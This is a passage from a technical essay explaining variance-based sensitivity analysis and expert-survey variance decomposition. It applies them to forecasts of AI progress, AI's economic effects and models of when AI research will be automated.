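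A high first-order index means that learning the input would reduce uncertainty even if nobody learned anything else. A total index near zero means that the analyst can fix the input at any value in its range with little effect on the output. A low first-order index doesn't justify fixing an input, as Jadun, Vimmerstedt and colleagues (2017) showed in *Application of a variance-based sensitivity analysis method*, using a model of three competing biofuel technologies. They varied nine inputs, each describing how quickly one technology gets cheaper with experience at one stage of its development. The input for the commercial stage of the third technology had a first-order index of only 1.3% but a total index of 14%. It mattered mainly in combination with other inputs, especially the one for the commercial stage of a rival technology. The nine first-order indices summed to 67%, so a third of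 the variance came from interactions.

The biofuel model contains a feedback loop, since a technology that attracts investment improves and then attracts more. Models in which AI speeds up AI research also have a feedback loop, so the interactions between their inputs may also be large.

Some interactions depend on the scale of measurement. Taking logarithms turns T = G/r into log T = log G − log r, where the effects of G and r add. The variance of two equally likely values is the square of half the distance between them. With natural logarithms, the variance is (ln 3 / 2)² = 0.302 for G and (ln 2 / 2)² = 0.120 for r. G therefore accounts for 72% of the variance in log years and r for 28%, with no interaction.

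### Estimating the indices by sampling

Real models have too many combinations of inputs to list in a table, so analysts estimate the indices by Monte Carlo sampling. The analyst draws two independent sets of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows. Each row contains one value for every input. For each input, the analyst also makes a hybrid set by copying A and replacing that input's column with the one from B. The analyst then runs the model once for every row of every set.

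Suppose one row of A has G = 6 and r = 0.5, which gives 12 years, and the same row of B has G = 2 and r = 1, which gives 2 years. The hybrid row for G takes G = 2 from B and r = 0.5 from A, which gives 4 years. The A run and the hybrid run differ only in G, so the 8-year difference between them is due to G. Half the average of these squared differences over all rows estimates the variance that remains when r is known. We halve the average because the squared difference between two independent draws is, on average, twice their variance. In the example this comes to 10, as before.

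The B run and the hybrid run have G in common and nothing else. If G has a large effect of its own, these two runs will tend to be both long or both short, and the correlation between them is the first-order index. Writing f for the model's result, the estimates that Jadun and colleagues used are:

First-order index ≈ average of f(B) × (f(hybrid) − f(A)), divided by Var(T)

Total index ≈ average of (f(A) − f(hybrid))², divided by 2 Var(T)

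Estimating both indices for k inputs takes N(k + 2) model runs, where N is the number of sampled rows (Plischke and Borgonovo, 2020, *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity*). With 2,000 rows, a model with 33 inputs, such as the AI Futures Model, would need 70,000 runs. If the model is slow, the analyst can fit a fast statistical approximation to a smaller number of runs and sample from that. Iooss and Prieur (2017, *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*) got satisfactory results this way from 200 runs of a three-input test function, but precision fell quickly with fewer runs.

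The indices are estimates, so they have error margins. Jadun and colleagues repeatedly resampled their 40,000 runs and found a 95% interval of 26.5% to 34.4% for their largest first-order index. Analysts can use such an interval to judge whether they have done enough runs, but not whether the experts gave sensible ranges.

### Changing one input at a time

A simpler method is to move one input from its low value to its high value, holding the others at baseline, and record how far the forecast moves. The results for all the inputs, drawn as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, form a tornado chart. Unlike Sobol indices, which are global because they vary all the inputs together, this method is local because it describes the model only around the baseline.

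In the example, the order of the bars depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Change in T from moving G | Change in T from moving r |
|---|---|---|
| G = 2, r = 1 | 4 years | 2 years |
| G = 2, r = 0.5 | 8 years | 2 years |
| G = 6, r = 1 | 4 years | 6 years |
| G = 6, r = 0.5 | 8 years | 6 years |

An analyst who starts from a large gap and fast progress would conclude that r matters more than G, although its share of the variance is less than half of G's. A middle baseline of G = 4 and r = 0.75 ranks the two inputs correctly. But T then never exceeds 8 years on the tornado chart, even though it has a 25% chance of being 12, because the chart never combines a large gap with slow progress.

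Bottlenecks can cause worse errors. Suppose a milestone requires both better chips and better algorithms, and each will be ready in either 5 or 15 years, with even odds. If the baseline is 15 years for both, speeding up only one makes no difference, so both bars have zero length. But each input alone explains a third of the variance, and their interaction explains the rest.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show how much this method leaves out. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere takes up about half of the cube's volume. The equivalent sphere takes up only 0.25% of the space with ten inputs, and about two parts in ten quadrillion with 33.

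These figures show how many combinations go untested, not how wrong the ranking is. If the inputs' effects simply add, a tornado chart loses nothing by leaving those combinations out. On a logarithmic scale, for example, the bars for G and r have the same lengths from every baseline. But few models are known to be this simple. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and could confirm that the model was linear in only 7% of them, yet about a third of the papers changed one input at a time. In medicine and economics, researchers often ran a Monte Carlo simulation to find the overall spread and then ranked the inputs with a tornado chart, even though the simulation had already given them the data for a better ranking.

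METR also changed one input at a time when it found that a single parameter in the AI Futures Model moved AC by 21 years. This shows that the parameter can matter a great deal, but not how much of the variance it accounts for.

### Correlated inputs

The size of the gap, G, and the rate of progress, r, might well be correlated. If AI research is harder than it looks, the gap is probably larger and progress is probably slower. If there is a 75% chance that G and r are either both favourable or both unfavourable, their correlation is −0.5, and the variance of log T rises by 45% because the two inputs more often shift T in the same direction.

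Learning G now removes 85% of the variance in log T, since it also provides evidence about r. Learning r removes 63%. These first-order indices still correctly measure the expected gain from learning each input, but they add up to 148%, so they can no longer be read as shares of the variance. The total indices fall to 37% for G and 15% for r, because anyone who knows one input can already partly guess the other.

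The direction of the correlation also matters. If a large gap usually came with fast progress, learning r alone would remove only about 2% of the variance. A high r would also suggest a larger gap, and the effects of the two on the forecast would nearly cancel.

Shapley effects turn these overlapping numbers into shares that add up to 100%. They use a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If we learn the inputs one after another, each input gets credit for the variance that learning it removes. Its Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders. In the correlated example, G gets 85% if it comes first and 37% if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 61%.

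| Variance of log T | First-order | Total | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, uncorrelated | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| r, uncorrelated | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| G, correlation −0.5 | 85% | 37% | 61% |
| r, correlation −0.5 | 63% | 15% | 39% |

If inputs are independent, the rule splits each interaction equally among the inputs involved. On the scale of years, where the interaction between G and r accounts for 7% of the spread, the Shapley effects are 68% for G and 32% for r. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) argues for the rule because it works with almost any form of dependence and never gives an input negative importance.

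Shapley effects give each input a single number, which cannot show how much of its credit comes from interaction and how much from correlation (*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, 2026). Shapley effects can also give credit to an input that has no effect on the output. In an example from Iooss and Prieur, the output depends on only one input, but a second input that has a correlation of 0.9 with the first gets 40.5% of the credit.

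Cho and Joseph favour an alternative, proportional marginal effects, which assigns such an input a share of zero. They also describe an input that has a tiny effect of its own but a correlation of 0.9 with an important one. Its Shapley effect is 20%, while its proportional marginal effect is less than a millionth.

Whether the Shapley result is a fault depends on what the ranking is for. Suppose a benchmark score doesn't affect when a milestone arrives but closely tracks the remaining gap. The score should get no credit in an explanation of what drives the date, but it could be very useful to a forecaster choosing what to measure, especially if the gap itself is hard to observe.

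Computing Shapley effects exactly means considering every subset of the inputs, and 33 inputs have 8.6 billion subsets, so analysts who estimate these effects usually sample random orders of the inputs instead. Most analysts do not estimate them at all. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues) reports that nearly all applications assume uncorrelated inputs, and warns that this can make the results badly biased or false.

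### Long tails and "never"

Variance works poorly for arrival dates with a long tail. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current methods hit a dead end and the milestone takes 300 years, whatever G and r are. The variance of T rises from 14 to about 1,708. Whether there is a dead end accounts for 99% of that variance, and the first-order index of G drops from 64% to 0.5%. These indices are calculated correctly, but they would be a bad guide for someone planning the next ten years. If a dead end means that the milestone never arrives, the variance is not finite and the indices do not exist.

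One remedy is to use the logarithm of the time remaining, which counts a doubling from 5 to 10 years the same as one from 50 to 100. In Lifland's forecast for AC, the late side has about 110 times the weight of the early side without the logarithm, and about 2.3 times with it if time is counted from the start of 2026. The second ratio changes with the starting date, however, and a logarithm does not help with the outcome "never".

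Taking logarithms can also change the ranking of inputs, as Plischke and Borgonovo warn. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (Yang, 2023) discusses a ratio of two skewed inputs, the same form as G/r. The two inputs have equal total indices on the original scale, but on a log scale the numerator accounts for 59% of the variance. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the forecast's user cares about differences in years or in proportions.

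Another option is to replace the date with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the milestone arrives by 2035. Each model run then counts as 1 or 0, with "never" counted as 0, and the same formulas apply. The drawbacks are that 2036 and 2300 count as the same answer and that the ranking depends on the deadline.

Other measures compare the whole distribution before and after learning an input. Borgonovo's delta is half the area between the old and new probability curves, averaged over the input's possible values. It stays the same if the analyst takes logarithms, and it can treat "never" as another outcome. But it ignores how far apart the outcomes are. In the original four-case example, learning either G or r rules out two of the four cases, so both have a delta of 0.5, even though G moves the expected date further.

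The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance has the same advantages and also takes account of the order of the dates, which makes it a better choice than delta for timelines. It is the largest gap between the old and new cumulative curves, which show the chance of arrival by each date. Averaged over the possible answers, it is 0.5 for G and 0.25 for r. A related method called PAWN can also focus on part of the range, such as the earliest dates, according to the SAFE Toolbox website.

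With the 2% chance of a dead end included, the ranking depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | G | r | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index, years | 0.5% | 0.2% | 99% |
| First-order index, log years | 39% | 15% | 45% |
| Average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The same thing happens in practice. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) describes a case with a heavy-tailed output in which a single input appeared to control nearly all the variance, but none of the whole-distribution measures gave the same ranking. If the user cares about one percentile, such as the date by which there is a 10% chance of arrival, an analyst can rank inputs by their effect on it using the indices in *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021).

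### How the experts' ranges affect the ranking

All these measures depend on the ranges the experts supplied. In the original example, the high value of G is three times the low value. Suppose the experts had been more confident about G and given a range half as wide in log terms, with the same centre, while everything about r stayed the same. G would then be either 2.63 or 4.56, and the high value would be about 1.73 times the low one.

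| | G alone | r alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original range, years | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| Halved range, years | 38% | 58% | 4% |
| Original range, log years | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Halved range, log years | 39% | 61% | 0% |

The ranking reverses on both scales, although nothing about AI has changed. The new ranking is right if the experts narrowed the range because they had learned something, and further research should then shift towards r. But if they were overconfident, the analysis steers researchers away from the input the experts understand least. An expert as badly calibrated as Ruth could easily cause this error.

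The shares also depend on the shape of each distribution. If the experts keep the original limits of 2 and 6 but spread their probability evenly in log terms between them, instead of putting it all on the two ends, the variance of log G falls by two-thirds. Its share then drops from 72% to 46%, which again puts r first. Experts who give only a low and a high value leave the choice of shape to the analyst.

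Some ranges may also be deliberately wrong. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's suggestion that modellers may adjust input uncertainty to get a more convenient result, and recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated the ranges.

A simple check is to calculate how much an input's range would have to change before the input fell in rank. The high value of r is exactly twice its low value, so with two equally likely values for each input, G ranks above r in log years as long as G's high value is more than twice its low value. Readers can then judge whether the experts know the gap to within a factor of two.

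## What expert panels show about AI progress and economic effects

The law of total variance can divide the variance in an expert panel's answers as well as in a model's output. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies forecasting methods, have applied it to two large surveys about AI. Disagreement between experts makes up half of the variance in one survey and about a sixth in the other, which asked about the whole economy.

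### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. About once a month, panel members answer five or six questions about AI and explain their reasoning. FRI will repeat some questions every year so it can track how opinions change and see whose forecasts were accurate once outcomes are known.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports on the panel's first three waves. The 339 experts were 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the best ways to improve the world, made up 28% of the experts who responded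 but 14% of those FRI invited. Reducing their weight to match their share of the invitations did not meaningfully change the results.

When a question has a numerical answer, each expert usually gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues fit a beta distribution to these three points if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, and a gamma distribution if it has only one limit. They then average the experts' distributions into a pooled distribution. As with Ruth's and Omar's dates, the average variance of the individual distributions is within-expert uncertainty, and the variance of their means is between-expert disagreement.

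The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. Experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts made up 53% of the variance on that question, and disagreement between experts made up the rest. Experts' own uncertainty also made up 53% for the share of ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars in 2030, and 41% for the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs. It made up 49% across all the questions that let experts express their uncertainty.

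The even split between within-expert uncertainty and disagreement among experts is only approximate. Half of each expert's probability lies below the 25th percentile or above the 75th, and the fitted curve alone determines how far it spreads. A normal curve and a Laplace curve, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, can pass through the same three symmetric points, but the Laplace curve has 89% more variance. If every expert's curve gained that much variance and kept the same mean, the within-expert share would rise from 49% to about 65%. Overconfidence would also make the within-expert share look too small and disagreement too important, because experts would understate their own uncertainty.

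The split also leaves out yes-or-no questions, some of which divided the panel sharply. A quarter of the experts gave a 30% chance or less that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 81% or more. The median forecast was 60% for 2040 and 20% for 2030.

### Vote shares are not probabilities

LEAP's broadest question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, an effective collaborator in the moderate one, and can surpass the best human minds and workers in the rapid one. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Murphy and colleagues first reported these numbers as the chance of each scenario.

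Readers objected that the question asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario when FRI surveys them at the end of 2030, which is a vote share rather than a probability. Suppose Ruth is certain that 30% of the panel will choose rapid progress and 70% will choose moderate. Her answer for rapid is 30%, although she sees no chance that it will get the most votes. Omar thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose rapid progress and a 70% chance that nobody will. The average vote share he expects is also 30%, but he thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance of getting the most votes.

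The objection is correct, and FRI changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The original answers still show roughly which way the panel leans. But an analyst should not use them as scenario probabilities, which are needed to divide variance by scenario.

### A survey with conditional forecasts

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Participants forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then forecast the economy again assuming each scenario in turn. The survey took eight hours on average.

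The scenarios are close to LEAP's and describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional.

- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. It writes good literature reviews, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
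- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent. It completes years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

On average, the economists put the probability of slow progress at 38.6%, moderate progress at 47.4% and rapid progress at 14.0%. Superforecasters put rapid progress at 12.6% and the public put it at 18.1%. The next table shows the median economist's forecasts for 2030. GDP growth is the annual average over the five years to 2030, and "overall" means the economist's forecast with no scenario assumed.

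| Economists' median forecast for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Growth in labour productivity per year | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 54.3% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
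| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |

These economists expect AI progress to affect adoption much more than growth. They forecast three times as many AI-assisted work hours in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, but GDP growth just 1.3 percentage points higher. The other groups' median growth forecasts for the rapid scenario were similar: 3.7% for both AI experts and superforecasters, and 3.5% for the public.

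*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, lists the reasons economists gave for such modest forecasts. Earlier technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, chip supply and data centres take years to expand. Ageing populations, trade wars and political instability could offset some of the gains.

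Only two of the 69 economists came from Karger and colleagues' separate recruitment list for well-known economists, such as Nobel Prize winners, so the summary's description of the participants as "leading economists" is generous. About 3% of the experts invited finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers by experience and region, but the results changed little. Reweighting cannot correct for any difference in opinion between people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI and those who aren't.

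### Dividing the variance into four parts

Karger and colleagues split the variance in experts' forecasts by scenario and by person to find out whether the experts disagree because they expect AI to progress differently or because they expect different effects from the same AI.

They had 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each person's overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, but only medians for the other two scenarios. They therefore merged slow and moderate progress into one scenario and worked out its distribution from the rest. If someone gives rapid progress a probability p, the overall mean is p times the rapid mean plus (1 − p) times the slow/moderate mean. The overall variance obeys a similar equation:

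Overall variance = p × rapid variance + (1 − p) × slow/moderate variance + p(1 − p) × (gap between the two means)²

A hypothetical economist gives the median answer to every question about growth and a 14% probability to rapid progress. The overall forecast has a median of 2.5% and an 80% range of 1.0% to 4.0%. In the rapid scenario, the median is 3.3% and the 80% range is 1.2% to 5.5%. If both forecasts are normally distributed, their variances are about 1.37 and 2.81. The equations then give the slow/moderate scenario a mean of about 2.4% and a variance of about 1.0.

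The analysts then pool everyone's distributions and split the total variance into four parts:

1. **Within scenario, within expert:** each expert's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known.
2. **Within scenario, between experts:** disagreement about growth in the same scenario.
3. **Between scenarios, within expert:** each expert's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.
4. **Between scenarios, between experts:** disagreement about how likely the scenarios are.

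The paper illustrates the method with two invented forecasters, A and B, who expect rapid progress to have an enormous effect.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if slow/moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Each forecaster's standard deviation is 0.9 points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 points otherwise. A's rapid forecast gets four times the weight of B's in the pool because A considers rapid progress four times as likely as B does, so the pooled rapid mean is 7.6%. The slow/moderate mean is 2.24%, which is 5.36 points lower. The average probability of rapid progress is 25%, so the variance between scenarios is 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36², or 5.39. The total variance is 6.05, so differences between the scenarios account for 89% of it.

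Most of that 89% is each forecaster's own uncertainty. The average of p(1 − p) for A and B is 0.165, and multiplying it by the squared gap gives 4.74, or 78% of the total. Disagreement between them, measured by the variance of their two probabilities, is only 0.0225, which gives 0.65, or 11%. Uncertainty within scenarios makes up another 7.8% of the total, and disagreement within scenarios makes up 3.1%.

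The answers of the real participants look nothing like this example. For GDP growth in 2030, Karger and colleagues found the following shares:

| Group | Within scenario, within expert | Within scenario, between experts | Between scenarios, within expert | Between scenarios, between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 79.1% | 15.5% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Economists | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
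| AI experts | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 83.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Public | 75.5% | 17.5% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

"All experts" combines the economists and the AI experts. They disagree roughly 40 times as much about growth within a scenario as about the scenarios themselves. Karger and colleagues got similar results for labour force participation, unemployment, household income and wealth inequality in 2030, where the two between-scenario parts together never exceeded 5.2% for the "All experts" group. Disagreement accounts for a larger share in the 2050 forecasts, but nearly all of it is again within scenarios.

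The 79.1% includes all the uncertainty from recessions, wars, trade policy and migration, which would make growth hard to predict even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, so it shouldn't be read as a measure of uncertainty about AI. To isolate the effect of AI, a survey could ask each expert for a probability distribution over how much faster the economy would grow in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Much of the uncertainty from other causes would then cancel out.

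### The dispute with Cunningham

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham had come to the opposite conclusion about why forecasts differ. He collected published estimates, such as a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and a forecast by three economists that it would add 2.8. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters disagree mostly about how quickly AI will improve, and less about its current economic impact, how fast it will spread, or how well it can substitute for human work.

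The people in the survey agreed less when they all assumed rapid AI progress, though they should have agreed more if Cunningham were right about them. The middle half of the economists' median growth forecasts ran from 2.0% to 3.0% overall, and from 2.9% to 4.5% if progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues also found that economists who gave rapid progress an above-average chance had slightly higher growth forecasts than those who gave it a below-average chance, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. Neither comparison depends on dividing the variance.

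FRI also gave a short version of the same survey to the LEAP panel in February 2026. The median economist on LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. But both groups' median forecast for overall growth to 2030 was 2.5%.

Cunningham may still be right about the public debate, which includes people with much more extreme views. Karger and colleagues describe the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Theoretical models at the other extreme assume that AI automates both production and research, and growth keeps accelerating. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that much of this gap comes from different assumptions about what AI can do. Few people at the optimistic extreme seem to have taken part in the survey, so it could not measure their disagreement with everyone else.

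### Testing the result

A short calculation shows why the scenarios account for so little of the variance. Together, the two between-scenario parts equal p(1 − p) times the squared gap between the pooled means, where p is the average probability of rapid progress. If p is 15% and rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, they equal 0.15 × 0.85 × 1², or about 0.13. The total variance for all experts is 2.25, so the scenarios can explain only about 6% of it. This is close to the published figure, so the small share does not come from an obscure step in the analysis.

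Changing the probability would make little difference. With a one-point gap, the share reaches its maximum of 11% when p is 50%. The same limit applies to disagreement about AI progress. If half the experts were certain of rapid progress and the other half were certain it would not happen, their disagreement would explain only 11% of a variance of 2.25. Strong disagreement about AI may therefore not show up in this analysis, because the experts think AI progress will have little effect on growth by 2030.

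The size of the effect matters much more, because the formula squares it. If p stays near 14% and the uncertainty within scenarios doesn't change, rapid progress would have to add about 4.2 points to annual growth for the scenarios to explain half of the variance. Some people expect far more. Karger and colleagues mention discussions of growth rising tenfold to around 30% a year, which no group in the survey forecast. Their conclusion therefore depends on the experts being right that even very capable AI will change growth slowly.

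Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides some disagreement about AI progress. The economists disagreed most about the slow scenario. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 16.8% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. The merger puts an economist who expects slow progress in the same scenario as one who expects moderate progress, so if their growth forecasts differ for that reason, the difference counts as disagreement about economics.

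A rough correction uses the published medians to treat the three scenarios separately, with growth rates of 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. This raises the between-scenario share for economists from about 5% to 8.5%. The part due to disagreement about AI progress would rise from 0.3% to perhaps 1% or 2%, which is still far below the share for disagreement within scenarios.

This correction cannot account for differences in what experts imagine within the rapid scenario, which has no upper limit. One expert might imagine AI that barely meets the description, and another AI far beyond it. The scenario also combines software with robots, so two people could accept it while picturing different machines. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because participants who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress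 in robotics. This explanation addresses the concern about robots better than the concern about the missing upper limit.

**Fitted normal curves.** A normal curve is symmetric and has thin tails, so it suits forecasts of ordinary growth but not a small chance of explosive growth. In the rapid scenario, the AI experts' median answers for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of growth were 2.2%, 3.7% and 6.5%. A normal curve fitted to these numbers puts the probability of growth above 10% at less than one in a thousand. The survey didn't include a question about this probability, and an expert who gave the same three answers might put it at 3%.

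The analysts also capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the variance. The cap is reasonable for describing typical opinion, but it limits the growth gap between scenarios and most affects the forecasts of people who think AI could transform the economy. It also reduces measured disagreement within the rapid scenario, so its effect on the comparison between the two kinds of disagreement is unclear.

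The analysts removed responses that implied a negative variance for the slow/moderate scenario, which is impossible. For example, if the imaginary median economist gave rapid progress a 50% chance instead of 14%, the rapid scenario alone would contribute half of 2.81, or about 1.41, to an overall variance of only 1.37. With these growth forecasts, any probability above about 36% implies a negative variance for the slow/moderate scenario.

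The people removed are therefore disproportionately those who think rapid progress is likely and are very unsure what it would do. Their answers may be inconsistent, or the normal curves may fit them badly. Either way, removing them probably makes the scenarios look less important. According to the paper's main text, 11% to 21% of economists were removed, depending on the question, but a table in the appendix gives 6% to 16%. For growth in 2030, the table gives 7% for economists, 22% for AI experts and 38% for the public. If only 7% of economists were removed, including them would be unlikely to change the economists' result much, but the AI experts' result deserves less confidence.

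None of these problems looks large enough to reverse the finding for economists in 2030. The scenarios could plausibly explain 10% of the variance instead of 5%, but they would explain most of it only if the experts expected much larger economic effects.

### Why the two panels give different shares

Disagreement among experts accounts for 51% of the variance in LEAP's forecasts and 16% in the growth forecasts from Karger and colleagues' experts. This difference is probably due mainly to the choice of questions. The survey showed participants the long record of GDP growth, and most of them stayed close to it but gave wide ranges because the economy is hard to predict. There is almost no past data on the share of work hours that AI assists, so experts have no common starting point for forecasting it.

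LEAP's own experts answered the growth question in the February 2026 wave, and their forecasts support this explanation. The middle half of their median forecasts ran from 2.2% to 3.1%, while the median answers for the 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.6% and 5.1%. Treating both spreads as normal gives a rough disagreement share of 13%. The same shortcut gives 55% for AI-assisted work hours, compared with 47% from the full method. LEAP's experts disagree a great deal about AI adoption and very little about growth, so differences in who took part cannot be the main explanation.

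The mix of professions also seems unimportant. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the main survey and only 23% in that LEAP wave, but the main survey's disagreement share was almost the same among AI experts alone (15%) as among economists alone (16%). Murphy and colleagues likewise found few differences between professions on LEAP.

Differences in method may explain some of the rest. Karger and colleagues asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles, while LEAP asked for the 25th and 75th, which leave more of each distribution to be filled in by the fitted curve. Replacing a normal curve with a Laplace curve through the same points raises the variance by 27% with the 10th and 90th percentiles and by 89% with the 25th and 75th. LEAP's split is therefore more sensitive to the choice of curve, though this does not show in which direction its result is wrong.

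The sum of the two between-expert parts of the four-way split also differs from the share that LEAP's method would give. For forecasters A and B, the two parts total 14%, but comparing only their overall forecasts gives 11%. A expects higher growth than B if progress is rapid and lower growth if it is not, and these differences partly cancel in the overall forecasts. This effect is too small to explain the difference between 51% and 16%.

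The share of variance that comes from disagreement among experts therefore depends on the question, and LEAP's even split does not apply to forecasts of growth. Asking experts to compare their reasons could narrow a pooled forecast of AI adoption considerably. For growth in 2030, more than four-fifths of the variance would remain even if the experts agreed completely on the average forecast.

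## Which inputs dominate models of when AI research is automated

Researchers can use a panel to measure how far experts disagree about a date, but they need a model to find which inputs the date depends on. In the best-known models of when AI will automate AI research, most input ranges come from the models' builders rather than a formal panel. The AI Futures Project bases some of its model's values on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". Thomas Kwa, who built a simpler model for METR, took its ranges from other models and from asking people informally, and describes them in similar terms.

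Modellers sometimes use surveys to help set an input's value, but these surveys can be tiny. The AI Futures Project checked its assumptions about research taste against a survey with 12 respondents. The rankings in this section therefore depend on how unsure a few modellers feel about each input.

### Biological anchors and the computation that AI needs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, used the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Her forecast combined that requirement with how quickly better algorithms would reduce it and how much computation developers could afford. A later summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, calls the training requirement the "most subjective factor" of the three.

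The uncertainty arose partly because nobody knew how long an AI would have to think about each training example, which Cotra called the horizon length (this is different from METR's time horizon). If ten seconds is enough, training takes about five orders of magnitude less computation than if each example needs a month. The report's median date was 2050.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept Cotra's training requirement and added a feedback loop. In this model, AI that can do some of the work speeds up research on algorithms and chips and raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs. With nearly the same distribution for the training requirement, its median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors implied.

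The date still depended heavily on the requirement. When Davidson switched from a distribution with a median of about 10³⁶ operations to one with a median of about 10³¹, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034, or about two years for each order of magnitude.

Davidson also ranked the inputs, by moving each one from a conservative value to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The ranking is for takeoff speed, meaning the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The most important inputs, in order, were:

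1. The computation needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks.
2. The "effective FLOP gap", which is how much more effective compute that AI needs than AI that can do 20% of the tasks.
3. How much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles.
4. How much software improves for a given increase in research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.
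6. How badly the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold up research.
7. How far longer thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

An input can affect takeoff speed and the date of full automation differently, so a ranking of inputs for one does not apply to the other. If the training requirement stays fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff but makes full automation happen sooner, because AI that can help with research arrives earlier.

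The top two inputs, the training requirement and the gap, also constrain each other. The gap cannot exceed the distance between today's AI and AI that can do everything, so a low training requirement rules out a wide gap. In a Monte Carlo simulation, Davidson redrew any combination of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, which lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3. Changing one input at a time ignores this constraint. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, written by the group that programmed the model, describes the parameter analysis as "superficial".

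### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project argues that AI's benchmark performance is now better evidence about the required computation than comparisons with the brain. Its December 2025 model starts from METR's measurements of AI time horizons, which have grown roughly exponentially. The simplest forecast would extend that trend to the time horizon required for an Automated Coder (AC).

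That forecast would ignore several things. Growth in computing power may slow, AI may speed up its own development, and each doubling of the time horizon may be easier or harder than the last. The model's 33 parameters cover these possibilities and the later stages, in which AI takes over the choice of experiments. Up to AC, it works roughly as follows, according to the developers' explanations and Kwa's summary in the online discussion *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025):

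1. Plot past time horizons against effective compute instead of the date.
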